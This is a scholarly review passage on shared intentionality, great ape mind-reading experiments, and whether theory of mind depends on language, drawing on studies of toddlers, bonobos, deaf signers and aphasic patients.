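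Older infants seem to pass Heintz and Scott-Phillips's test of whether common ground alone can change how someone interprets a gesture. Tomasello and colleagues describe 18-month-olds who were helping an adult put toys in a basket. When she pointed at a toy, they put it in the basket. If they had been stacking rings on a post with her instead, they responded to the same gesture by bringing the toy to the post. In the most telling condition, a second adult came in during the tidying and pointed at the toy in the same way. Infants did not put it in the basket for her, and mostly seemed to think she was inviting them to look at it. An infant who was simply in the middle of tidying up would have put the toy away whoever pointed.

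Younger infants keep track of shared experience too. In another experiment, an adult and a 12-month-old played together with two objects, then the adult left and the infant played with a third. When she came back, she gestured vaguely towards all three and said, "Wow! Cool! Can you give me that?" Infants gave her the one she hadn't played with. In a related study, 14-month-olds only watched while the adult inspected the first two objects on her own, and they could not tell which object was new to her. Infants seem to have relied on what they had done with the adult, even though watching her would have given them the same information.

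### When a partner stops

Felix Warneken and colleagues (2006) looked for shared goals in toddlers by having an adult abandon a joint task. Children aged 18 and 24 months worked with him on problems that needed two people, such as pulling opposite ends of a tube to get at the stickers inside, until he stopped at a planned moment. Tomasello and Carpenter report that all the children at both ages communicated with him in some way to try to get him to rejoin, while three young chimpanzees in the study never did. In a similar study, many 14-month-olds also tried to get the adult to rejoin.

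The children seem to have wanted more than practical help. They also took part in social games that had no prize, and after getting a toy out of the apparatus, they often put it back so that the activity could start again.

Satne and Salice think Bratman's account cannot explain why a child would put the ball back in the tube, because once the ball is out, the goal has been reached and nobody has a reason to continue. That depends on what the goal was. *Understanding and sharing intentions* gives the example of a child approaching a closed box with her new scissors. She will be happy if somebody else opens it first and she only wanted it open, but upset if she wanted to cut it open herself. Similarly, a child's goal can be to play with a partner, and Bratman's first condition is that each person intends that they act together. A child with that goal has good reason to put the ball back.

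The study provides less support for Gilbert. A toddler who beckons an adult back wants him to continue, but she may not know that he owes it to her. To find out, researchers would have to compare how she reacts to a partner who had agreed to play with her and to one who had merely joined in.

### Whether the account presupposes what it explains

Tomasello also uses shared intentionality to explain how humans came to think objectively, meaning about how things are regardless of who is looking. Satne worries that such explanations go round in a circle:

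1. Objective thinking develops through cooperation and shared practices.
2. People need intelligence to take part in those practices.
3. Intelligence requires thoughts that are about something.
4. Such thoughts already require objective thinking.

Joint intentionality could break the circle if partners at this stage can cooperate without yet thinking objectively. But Tomasello says that their mutual knowledge has "an underlying recursive structure", in which each knows that the other knows, and so on. Satne objects that someone who can do this, and can compare two perspectives on the same object, already seems to have the kind of thinking that cooperation was meant to explain. Moll, in *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, similarly doubts that our ancestors' behaviour changed first and then changed their cognition.

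Satne and Salice apply the objection to toddlers, who probably can't form the beliefs about beliefs that Bratman's fourth condition seems to require. This is a problem for Tomasello, who uses Bratman's conditions to describe what small children do. It matters little for Bratman's own account, because he meant the conditions to be sufficient for sharing an intention but not necessary.

Their alternative treats the "we" as primitive. Infants conform to the people around them, coordinate their movements with others and directly perceive emotions, all without representing anyone's point of view. Babies of two to four months adjust their bodies when an adult is about to pick them up. Eight-month-olds reach for things beyond their grasp more often when an adult sits beside them, as if they expected help.

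Tomasello, in *Response to Commentators*, complains that accounts of this sort are "vague at all the key places". He answers the charge of circularity by arguing that evolution can work in steps. Great apes already collaborate in a way, with each individual pursuing its own goal. When new circumstances made collaboration more valuable, individuals who happened to be able to form joint goals did better than those who couldn't, and their descendants spread. The early collaboration required only ape skills, but it created the conditions in which natural selection favoured new ones.

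This answers the evolutionary version of the objection, provided that apes can do enough to get the process started. It doesn't answer the objection about toddlers, because natural selection can't change a child between her first and second birthdays. Tomasello could answer that one by requiring less reasoning of toddlers. He says that he often takes just one idea from a philosopher and sometimes modifies it, and in the work on pointing, "knowing together" means only that both people know that they both know. Even that takes little reasoning when there is a shared basis of the kind Lewis described. For example, a child and an adult holding the same tube can each see that the other is holding it.

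Tomasello still thinks that recursive mind-reading must have evolved at some point in humans, perhaps starting with thoughts like "he sees me seeing the banana", but he admits that he hasn't solved this problem. The infants' behavior in the experiments doesn't require such thoughts. Tomasello and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether one-year-olds understand that a person who points wants her intention to be recognized. Children of one or two don't seem to use tricks like that of the café customer who secretly moved her cup.

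However, if the requirements for sharing a goal or attending jointly are low enough for toddlers to meet, apes are more likely to meet them too, and Tomasello's account depends on apes not meeting them.

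## What great apes do and do not do

If the rare part behind language was social, great apes should lack some social ability that humans have. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) lists goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge among the things apes understand about others. Apes might still lack an understanding of false belief, a wish to inform others, or the ability to do things jointly.

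### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Human brains are roughly three times as large as apes' brains, so people may be cleverer than apes at everything, with language as one result. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward as containers changed places, or choosing a tool that works. The other six were social, and included following someone's gaze, learning a solution by watching, and using a person's hints to find hidden food.

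On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right on about 68% of trials, and the orangutans on about 59%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and at using a stick to get a reward that was out of reach. On the social tasks, the children were right on about 74% of trials and both ape species on 33 to 36%.

This is evidence that general cleverness isn't the whole difference between children and apes, but it doesn't show that social skills came before language. The children had been talking for about a year and may have learned some of what they knew about people that way. The test battery also had no false-belief task, and some of its social tasks depend on motive as well as skill. A chimpanzee that ignores a hint about hidden food may not understand the hint, or may not expect anybody to give food away.

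### What a rival can see

Chimpanzees look much more capable when they compete for food. Tomasello describes experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues in which a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one looked into a room from opposite sides. One piece of food lay in the open, and another lay behind a small barrier where only the low-ranking animal could see it. A dominant chimpanzee will take any food it can see, and the low-ranking animals went for the hidden piece much more often.

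The subordinates made the same choice when the experimenters gave them a head start and kept the dominant's door shut, so they were not just reacting to what the dominant did. When the barrier was transparent, they chose the two pieces of food equally often.

Chimpanzees also keep track of what a rival saw earlier. In another experiment, the low-ranking animal always watched the experimenters hide a piece of food, and the dominant sometimes watched too. Low-ranking animals tended to leave the food alone if the dominant had seen it being hidden, but they went for it if the experimenters then replaced that dominant with one who had seen nothing.

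Earlier tests had made chimpanzees look much less perceptive. In one by Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy, chimpanzees gesturing to people did not distinguish between someone with a blindfold over the eyes and someone with one on the forehead.

### King Kong and the haystacks

Knowing what a rival has seen is not the same as understanding that he can be wrong. For years apes failed every false-belief test in which they had to make a choice. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, asked less of them. They showed short videos to 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. In one version of the first video:

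1. A man watches someone in a King Kong costume hide in one of two haystacks.
2. The man goes out through a door and shuts it.
3. King Kong moves to the other haystack, then runs away altogether.
4. The man comes back with a stick and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks.

In two earlier clips, the apes had seen the man hit the haystack that King Kong was in. The test was which haystack they would look at first this time. King Kong had gone, so an ape that considered only where he really was had no reason to prefer either. In a second version, the man left only after seeing King Kong change haystacks, so apes could not succeed in both versions by always looking at the first hiding place or always looking at the last.

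Of the 30 apes that looked at one of the haystacks during the man's walk, 20 looked first at the one where he should have expected King Kong to be. Random looking would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In a second experiment, King Kong stole a stone and hid it under one of two boxes. Seventeen of 22 apes looked first at the correct box, which would happen by chance less than one time in fifty.

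The effect is not large and depends on the video. When the same apes watched the haystack videos again, 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other, which is not reliably better than chance on its own. A version with the roles of man and King Kong reversed failed because 28 of 41 apes looked at neither haystack. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes might be responding to simple visual cues rather than to what the man believed. In a control experiment with inanimate stand-ins, 14 of 22 apes looked first at the matching place, which is not reliably above chance but not far below the 20 of 30 in the first experiment.

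### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Povinelli and Derek Penn raised a deeper objection in 2007, arguing that no experiment had yet shown that animals have anything like a theory of mind. A chimpanzee that avoids food its rival has seen may think that the rival knows where the food is, or it may follow a rule about behaviour, such as "stay away from food that was hidden while a dominant was facing it". Both lead to the same choice. The haystack experiment has the same problem, as Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge, because an ape could succeed by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

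Heyes had proposed a way to separate the two explanations. An animal first learns for itself whether it can see through an unfamiliar object, and is then tested on what it expects of someone else behind the same object. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) ran this test with 47 apes and two white cloth screens. The screens looked identical from a distance, but up close the apes could see through only one of them. Each ape became familiar with just one screen.

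All the apes then watched the same video. A man watches King Kong hide an object in one of two boxes, and then the man hurries behind the screen. While he is there, King Kong moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. When the man comes out and reaches between the boxes, an ape that knows the screen is opaque should expect him to try the first box, while an ape that knows it is see-through should expect him to know that both are empty. Since the man behaves identically for both groups, a rule about his behaviour alone would lead both groups to look at the same place.

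Kano and colleagues scored each ape by

(*T* − *D*) / (*T* + *D*),

where *T* is the time it spent looking at the first box and *D* the time it spent looking at the other. The score is 0 for an ape that divides its time equally and 1 for an ape that looks only at the first box. Apes that knew the screen as opaque scored reliably above 0, while the others didn't. However, 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box. First looks, which had been the main measure in 2016, showed no effect, since only 7 of 13 apes in the opaque group looked first at the correct box.

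A critic can still rescue the rule by rewording it to say that people look for things where they last had a clear line of sight to them. But an ape that uses this rule has to learn from its own experience what blocks the view and then apply that to somebody else, so the rule fills much of the role of the thought "he can't see it". The critic would also need further rules to explain chimpanzees that hide their approach from a competitor, or choose food they can reach silently when he might hear them. No single experiment can refute the objection, but it explains less with each rule the critic adds.

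Whether apes understand beliefs is a separate question. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have described a simpler system, which tracks where someone last encountered an object without representing what he believes about it. This system would be enough for the haystack and box tests, but it would fail when someone is mistaken about identity. Suppose a man is afraid of a masked burglar and doesn't know that she is his neighbour. To predict that he will greet her warmly when she isn't wearing the mask, an observer has to understand what he believes about her. Kano and colleagues call for tests of this kind with apes.

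Tomasello also doubts that apes understand beliefs. He argues that understanding a belief means comparing someone's perspective with how things really are, and that an ape can look at an object without making that comparison. He adds that apes have consistently failed tests in which they had to act on another's false belief. There is at least one partial exception. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), David Buttelmann, Tomasello and their colleagues found that apes helped a person differently depending on whether his belief about an object's location was true or false.

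Much less may be enough for language to begin. Richard Moore's forager needed to know only what her companion wanted and what he had seen, and chimpanzees seem to know both things about a rival. If they still don't tell each other where food is, the reason may be what they want from each other.

### When someone points for them

In the object-choice task, someone hides food in one of two containers, and a helpful person points to the right one. Toddlers find this easy, but chimpanzees often look where the person is pointing and then choose at random.

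Hare and Tomasello (2004) compared this with a competitive version. The experimenter first established himself as a rival for the food, then reached towards the right container as if trying to get it, instead of pointing. Chimpanzees did better with the rival than with the helper, even though both extended an arm towards the food. Hare and Tomasello's explanation fits the theory of shared intentionality well. A chimpanzee can infer that a rival straining to reach a container wants what is in it, so there must be food there. To understand the helper, the chimpanzee has to realise that he is showing where the food is for the chimpanzee's benefit, which is a strange idea to an animal whose companions seldom do that. However, straining and pointing also look somewhat different, and a captive chimpanzee may have seen far more of one than of the other.

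### When they call and point for others

Wild chimpanzees sometimes seem to warn each other. Catherine Crockford and colleagues (2012) put model snakes in the path of chimpanzees in a Ugandan forest. A chimpanzee that found a snake gave more alarm calls when its companions had not seen it than when they already knew about it. The caller may have been reacting to its companions' behaviour, or may have been more frightened among animals wandering towards a snake. Crockford's team later addressed the first possibility by playing recordings of an unseen companion. Chimpanzees called more if they had just heard a relaxed call than if they had heard an alarm.

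In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos in calmer conditions. One was Kanzi, aged 43, famous for learning to communicate with printed symbols. Each bonobo sat across a table from a man and watched a second experimenter put food under one of three cups. A screen stood between the man and the cups. On some trials it had a window that let him see where the food went, and on others it did not. Once the screen was gone, the man waited ten seconds, looking over the cups and asking aloud where the food was. If he found the food, the bonobo received it.

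Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. They pointed more often, and sooner, when the man had not seen the food go in. The odds of their pointing when he had seen it were 0.29 times the odds when he had not. Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three had communicated more with the ignorant partner. She called the study a valuable contribution to the debate but wanted to see it repeated with more animals.

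Two other objections appeared within months. In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) thinks the bonobos may have learned when pointing gets them food. In the warm-up trials, the man always saw where the food went and always revealed it, so a bonobo had no need to point. When the man had not seen it, a bonobo that did nothing got the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning in their data, but that doesn't rule out habits formed in the warm-up or over years of living with keepers. Tauzin adds that in his own larger study, apes could adjust their pointing but, unlike human infants, did not use it to give ignorant or mistaken partners more relevant information.

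Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence the man but doubt that they thought of him as ignorant. A prisoner who sees a stranger pass her window may bang on the glass and point at the key without having any idea what he knows. A bonobo may likewise have pointed because it had no expectation about what the man would do. To show that apes attribute ignorance, researchers would have to test whether they expect an ignorant person to look for information, or are surprised when he finds food on his first try in one of 50 places. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, agreed that their experiment alone could not rule out this explanation. They still think that attributing ignorance explains the pointing better, given the other evidence that apes keep track of beliefs.

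Whoever is right about ignorance, the bonobos were pointing to request food. The one-year-olds who pointed out a dropped pen got nothing for it. Anke Bullinger and colleagues (2011) compared the two motives directly by letting chimpanzees and two-year-olds point to a hidden tool that an experimenter needed. Both species pointed reliably when she would use the tool to get them a reward, but only the children did when the reward was for her.

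Apes sometimes want to help. Chimpanzees will pass a person an object he is reaching for. Tan, Ariely and Hare (2017), in *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups*, found that bonobos helped strangers get food even when the strangers did not ask for it. Chimpanzees seem to need more prompting. According to *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, their helping virtually disappears in some experiments unless the partner signals a need, for instance by stretching out an arm or shaking a chain. The signal may make the partner's goal clearer or simply draw attention to the apparatus. The chimpanzee may also be helping just to stop the partner's pestering. A motive to inform others requires more initiative than this, because a person who doesn't know that she has dropped her pen will not signal that she needs it.

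### Starting and finishing together

Tomasello's theory also implies that apes lack joint commitment, the shared obligation that Margaret Gilbert found in two people who have agreed to walk together. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2021) separates that feeling of obligation from the process by which people enter and leave a joint activity. Two friends, for example, usually look at each other and greet each other before they start a conversation, and say something like "okay" and "see you next week" before they part.

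Heesen and colleagues looked for similar openings and closings in 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive chimpanzees and bonobos. They counted an opening if the animals exchanged looks and signals before they began, and a closing if at least one of them looked at the other or signalled before they parted.

| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Bouts with an opening | 90% | 69% |
| Bouts with a closing | 92% | 86% |
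| Average length of opening | 12.7 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Average length of closing | 16.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |

Bonobos also kept their openings and closings shorter with close partners, much as people are usually less formal with friends than with strangers.

An ape may look at its partner before rough play only to make sure it won't get bitten, so these exchanges need not involve obligation. How apes behave after an interruption is more informative. Two bonobos, Lisa and Vic, once stopped grooming to investigate a noise, then returned and used looks and gestures to resume the same roles. In another study, Heesen's team interrupted bonobos on purpose and found that they were more likely to resume a shared activity than a solitary one. By contrast, the three young chimpanzees in Warneken's study never tried to get a human partner to rejoin.

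*The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* offers the simpler explanation that Lisa and Vic liked grooming and wanted more of it. The usual sign of a commitment is that someone continues to her own disadvantage, for example by helping a partner finish after getting her own share. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* takes a more favourable view of apes, but its data do not show whether an ape that resumes an activity expects its partner to share its intention. The same doubt applies to the toddlers who beckoned an adult back.

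There is also less evidence about common ground than about mind-reading. *Bonobos modify communication signals according to recipient familiarity* describes bonobos that signalled differently to their keeper and to an unfamiliar person, as if they allowed for what each would understand. But they may have done so only because they felt differently about a stranger. A better test would give an ape and a person a new shared experience and then check whether the ape later relies on it, as 12-month-olds do when an adult asks for "that".

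### Whether the comparison is fair

The psychologist David Leavens and his colleagues have long objected that such studies compare upbringings as well as species. The children come from homes where people point things out to them every day, while many of the apes have grown up in institutions. During testing, a child usually faces an adult of her own species with a parent close by, while an ape faces a human, often through mesh or a plastic panel. Nobody would attribute the whole difference between children raised in orphanages and children raised in families to genes. Upbringing matters for pointing, since captive apes often point for their keepers, whereas wild apes hardly ever point.

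Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, which they describe as the richest environments available to captive apes, and had grown up in close contact with human carers. The chimpanzees also matched the children on the physical tasks, which would be surprising if captivity had stunted them generally. But a poor social upbringing could harm social skills in particular, and being fed by keepers is not the same as being shown things by parents. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. They think children inherit a special ability to learn from the people around them.

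The better reply is that if upbringing explained everything, apes that have lived closely with people should point things out just to inform them or share an interest, as one-year-olds do. Kanzi spent his life among people who talked to him, but in Townrow and Krupenye's experiment, he and his companions could get food by pointing. The experiment gave them no opportunity to point for any other reason, though, and very few apes have such a history. A fair test would need many apes and children with comparable upbringings, which nobody is likely to arrange.

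The gap between apes and humans has narrowed most in keeping track of what others see and know. Apes do this in several settings, though it is unclear whether they understand false belief or represent ignorance as such. Tomasello can still argue that the motive to inform and jointness are distinctively human. The case for the motive is stronger, because apes that can point have mostly done so to get something for themselves. The case for jointness depends on a sense of obligation that researchers have found hard to demonstrate in both toddlers and apes.

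## Whether mind-reading makes language possible or language makes mind-reading possible

Apes keep track of what a rival has seen, and they have no language, so some mind-reading can develop without it. The social account requires that our ancestors had at least that much before they had words. But children usually come to understand false belief only after they have been talking for a couple of years, and they may learn it by talking. If so, language can't have required an understanding of false belief. The order also matters for machines, because if people learn much of their theory of mind through language, a machine trained only on language might learn it too.

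### Deaf children who meet language late

Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign when the child is born. Many struggle to learn a spoken language and can reach school age with little language of any kind. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* explains that because these children usually have no other developmental problem, researchers can study the effects of missing language fairly cleanly.

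Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Children with deaf parents had signed since infancy and did as well on false-belief tasks as hearing children. Those with hearing parents lagged behind, even on tasks that used hardly any words, so the wording of the questions can't explain their delay.

Nicaragua provides a more extreme case. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had only the gestures they used with their families. Then new schools brought deaf children together, and the first arrivals developed a simple sign language, which younger children learned and made richer. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared eight signers from the first group with ten from the second. Scientific American describes the picture story they used. One boy leaves the room, and another moves a toy. The participant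 then chooses a final picture, which shows the first boy looking either where the toy was or where it is now.

The older signers had lived among people for longer, but they generally failed the task and used few signs for mental states. The younger ones did much better. Two years later, some of the older signers had learned more of the language, and their understanding of false belief had also improved. Social experience doesn't easily explain this improvement, because they already had plenty of it.

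The sample of eighteen people was small, and they were not randomly assigned to groups. Morgan and Kegl's *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* reports a similar pattern among 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39, where access to sign language by age ten strongly predicted success. Ten is unlikely to be a strict deadline, since adults in the other study improved.

In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested deaf adults who had never learned a shared sign language and still used homesign, gestures they had invented themselves. These adults could work out what someone else sees. They could also do the false-photograph task, in which the experimenter photographs an object, moves it, and asks where it is in the picture. Yet they failed false-belief tasks, which involve an out-of-date belief rather than an out-of-date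 picture.

Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, challenges the view that low scores on false-belief tests reveal a gap in theory of mind. Findings about deaf adults also conflict. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which the age at which deaf young adults had learned to sign didn't predict their scores on harder tasks, such as understanding sarcasm. However, the test was probably written, so it may have measured how well they read.

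The Nicaraguan results count against the view that people had to understand false belief before they could develop language. The first signers built the beginnings of a language, yet most of them still failed the false-belief test as adults. The results are compatible with Tomasello's view, because the signers wanted to communicate and could attend to things together, and he thinks those abilities had to come first. Richard Moore's forager could also have communicated without understanding false belief.

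### Teaching children to say what someone thinks

The linguist Jill de Villiers thinks that sentences with complement clauses give children a format for holding on to what someone else believes while knowing that it is wrong. In "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket", the complement clause is the part after "thinks", and it can be false without making the whole sentence false. The relative clause in "Anne found the marble that Sally put in the basket" also sits inside a larger sentence, but if Sally never put a marble in the basket, something is wrong with the whole sentence.

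Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg tested this in 2003 with 60 preschoolers who had failed tests of both false belief and complement sentences. They randomly assigned the children to practise complement sentences, relative clauses or false-belief tasks. The complement group heard about characters who did one thing and said they had done another, and had to report what the characters said. This group got better at false-belief tasks without practising them, but the relative-clause group did not improve on those tasks. False-belief practice improved false-belief scores but had no effect on grammar.

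In the same year, Heidemarie Lohmann and Tomasello trained 138 three-year-olds using objects that look like one thing but are another. Some children talked with an adult about what each object seemed to be and what it was, without words like "think". Others practised complement sentences about ordinary objects. Both groups improved, and children who got both kinds of training improved most. Children who handled the deceptive objects with little talk did not improve. So complement sentences help, but conversation about differing points of view can help without them.

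German is a further difficulty for de Villiers because its speakers also use a "that" clause for wanting ("Mother wants that Andreas goes to bed"). Josef Perner and colleagues (2003) found that German-speaking children understood such sentences well before they understood "says that", "thinks that" or false belief. She can reply that a wish isn't true or false in the way a belief is, so these sentences don't teach children how to represent a false belief.

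Children with better language tend to do better on false-belief tests, but language explains only part of the difference between them. Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack (2007) pooled 104 studies of 8,891 children under seven and found a correlation of about 0.43. Language ability accounted for about 18% of the variation in false-belief scores, or 10% after they allowed for age. Early language predicted later false-belief scores more strongly than early false-belief scores predicted later language. *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech* describes one study in which early grammar predicted later theory of mind, but early theory of mind didn't predict later language.

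Children with specific language impairment, who have trouble with language without an obvious cause such as deafness, show a larger gap. Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* (2016) reports a meta-analysis of 17 studies with 745 children aged 4 to 12. Those with the impairment scored 0.98 standard deviations below other children their age on theory of mind. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child with the impairment did worse than about 84% of the others.

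### Mind-reading as a kind of literacy

Cecilia Heyes, the psychologist who questioned the ape videos, draws the strongest conclusion from this evidence. In a 2014 article with the neuroscientist Chris Frith, she argued that people learn to read minds much as they learn to read print. Adults teach children the skill, mostly in conversation ("He's cross because he thought you'd taken it"). Infants may inherit mechanisms for accurately predicting what people will do, but on this view they don't inherit the concept of belief. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* summarises her broader position, that we are born with tendencies slightly different from those of other primates, and that a rich culture builds skills such as theory of mind and language from them.

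Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a capacity for it, yet literate adults have a patch of cortex that responds to written words. So a brain region that specialises in a task doesn't prove that people inherit the ability. Theory of mind also has specialised regions, including the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear, which becomes more selective for thoughts about mental states as children grow up. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* links late exposure to sign language with less of this selectivity, as Heyes would expect.

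Heyes's view also implies that children should learn more slowly where adults seldom discuss thoughts. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble (2013) found that most children in Samoa, where people tend not to speculate about others' thoughts, did not pass a false-belief task until about the age of eight. But *A commentary on theory of mind* points out that in Melanesian cultures with a similar reluctance, children apparently still read minds and learn not to talk about it. It is also unclear how much teaching Heyes's account requires. Children need years of lessons to read print, but they learn to understand false beliefs much as they learn to talk, at home from parents who rarely set out to teach them.

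### People who have one without much of the other

If thinking about beliefs always required sentences, people who lost their grammar should also lose that ability. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) tested a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. He could not build sentences and had great trouble understanding them, but he still solved false-belief problems. Ian Apperly and colleagues (2006) described another man with badly damaged grammar who passed second-order tests.

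*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* argues that the patients in such studies had mainly lost their grammar and still understood single words well, so they may have kept some inner speech. People with a more general loss of language would provide a better test. A recent result also suggests that mind-reading may depend on grammar. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, 14 people with a degenerative disease that attacks grammar did worse than healthy people on false-belief tests that used wordless videos. Patients who were better at repeating complex sentences tended to do better on these tests. Such a disease can also damage other abilities, so loss of grammar may not be the cause.

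All of these people grew up with language. The two men show that an adult can reason about beliefs with very little grammar, but they may have needed grammar to learn how.

Language and mind-reading rely on largely different brain tissue in adults. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports brain recordings from 43 people as they listened to stories about people's thoughts, watched silent films on similar themes, or heard an explanatory text that wasn't about anyone's mind. Activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked the stories and the silent films, but tracked the explanatory text only weakly. The language network responded more to language than to silent films. However, *Meaning as mentalization* cites evidence that the two networks work closely together when people interpret words. Like the earlier evidence, these brain imaging findings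 don't show how the theory-of-mind network came to do its job.

Autistic people are sometimes cited as the opposite case, fluent language without the usual mind-reading. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne task to 20 autistic children, and 16 failed. Twelve of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, although their language was less advanced on average. Language still matters among autistic children. Francesca Happé (1995) estimated that they have an even chance of passing once their vocabulary matches that of an average nine-year-old, while other children have the same chance with the vocabulary of an average four-year-old. Perhaps autistic children who pass rely more on language to work out the answer. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, argues that delayed language explains only part of autistic children's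 difficulty.

Many autistic adults speak in long, complex sentences and pass false-belief tests, yet may take "It's cold in here" as only a comment on the temperature. Mastering grammar evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will interpret hints in the usual way. But this doesn't mean that autistic people lack theory of mind. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reviews decades of inconsistent findings, including large studies in which the theory-of-mind network responded similarly in autistic and other people. Some of the difficulty may also come from a mismatch between speaker and listener. When Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had people pass a story along a chain, chains of autistic people retained as much of it as chains of non-autistic people.

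### What became of the infant results

The most direct way to show that mind-reading comes before language would be to find it in infants, and in 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon seemed to do so. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* explains, they showed 15-month-olds an actor who hid a toy that later moved without her knowledge. The infants looked longer when she searched in the toy's new place than when she searched where she had left it, as if her searching in the new place surprised them. Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance at where someone with a false belief was about to reach. Krupenye's King Kong films used the same method with apes.

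Southgate's result has not held up. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 160 two-year-olds, using the original films and working with two of the original researchers. Even on the practice trials, where the children didn't have to think about a false belief, only about half of them looked at the right place. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method can't test for false-belief understanding at this age, which leaves open whether infants have it.

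In another large replication, Kaltefleiter (2022) used two false-belief films. In the first, the person's belief matched the last place the object had been before it disappeared, and in the second, it matched an earlier place. Children did better than chance on the first film and worse than chance on the second, as one would expect if they were simply looking at the last place they had seen the object.

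More than 30 laboratories in the ManyBabies 2 project, including supporters and critics of the infant results, then designed a new film together. The film involves only knowledge and ignorance, not false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

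1. A mouse runs from a bear and hides in one of two boxes, then moves to the other.
2. The bear either sees the move or is at the back of the scene and misses everything.
3. The bear enters a tunnel with an exit near each box, and stays out of sight for four seconds.

The main question was how viewers divided their looking between the two exits during those four seconds. The following figures are based on estimates in the manuscript, which Zimmer includes in her thesis.

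| Share of looking at the exit near the mouse | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults watching the film took account of what the bear knew. Toddlers looked more at the mouse's exit when the bear did not know where the mouse was, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Schuwerk and colleagues suggest several after-the-fact explanations. Toddlers watched the mouse as it changed boxes and glanced at the bear less than adults did, so they may have lost track of what the bear had seen. They may even have expected the mouse to give itself away to keep the game going. The adults' results show that the film can detect mind-reading in people who have it, but it may have been too complicated for two-year-olds.

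Other methods still produce positive results. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) found that toddlers judge characters by their intentions even when a character tries to help but fails because of a false belief. But Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that children could pass some of the infant tests by tracking only who knows something and who doesn't. The case for an early concept of belief is much weaker than it looked in 2007.

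### A simple kind before language and an explicit kind through it

Many researchers now favour a compromise. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that young children first have a practical grasp of belief, which lets them respond to a mistaken person while interacting with her. At preschool age they become able to compare her view with the facts and predict what she will do. On a version that gives language a larger role, simple mind-reading comes before words and makes them learnable, while explicit mind-reading depends on language. In *The Interface of Language and Theory of Mind*, de Villiers (2007) thinks that language and theory of mind influence each other. Toddlers probably need some early theory of mind to work out what a new word refers to, and language matters more at the false-belief stage.

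This fits the training experiments and the homesigners, who can work out what others see but fail false-belief tasks. The evidence for the simple kind in infants now comes less from where they look and more from how they interact with people. One-year-olds' pointing seems to take account of what an adult needs and has seen. That is enough for Tomasello's account, but it is in tension with ManyBabies 2, in which older children did not distinguish knowledge from ignorance as predicted. One-year-olds have also been listening to people talk for a year, so even their pointing is not strictly independent of language.

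The compromise is also hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any success before the age of four to the simple kind and any failure to the lack of the explicit kind. To make it testable, they have to say what the simple kind cannot do, as Apperly and Stephen Butterfill did with their prediction about mistaken identity. They also have to explain how a child gets from one kind to the other. Complement sentences can give her a way to express a false belief, but she still has to work out that "thinks" refers to something in Sally's head. Zimmer found that 27-month-olds already distinguish "He knows it is in there" from "He thinks it is in there", looking more at the box that the character "knows" about, but the children may have noticed only that "knows" goes with reliable information.

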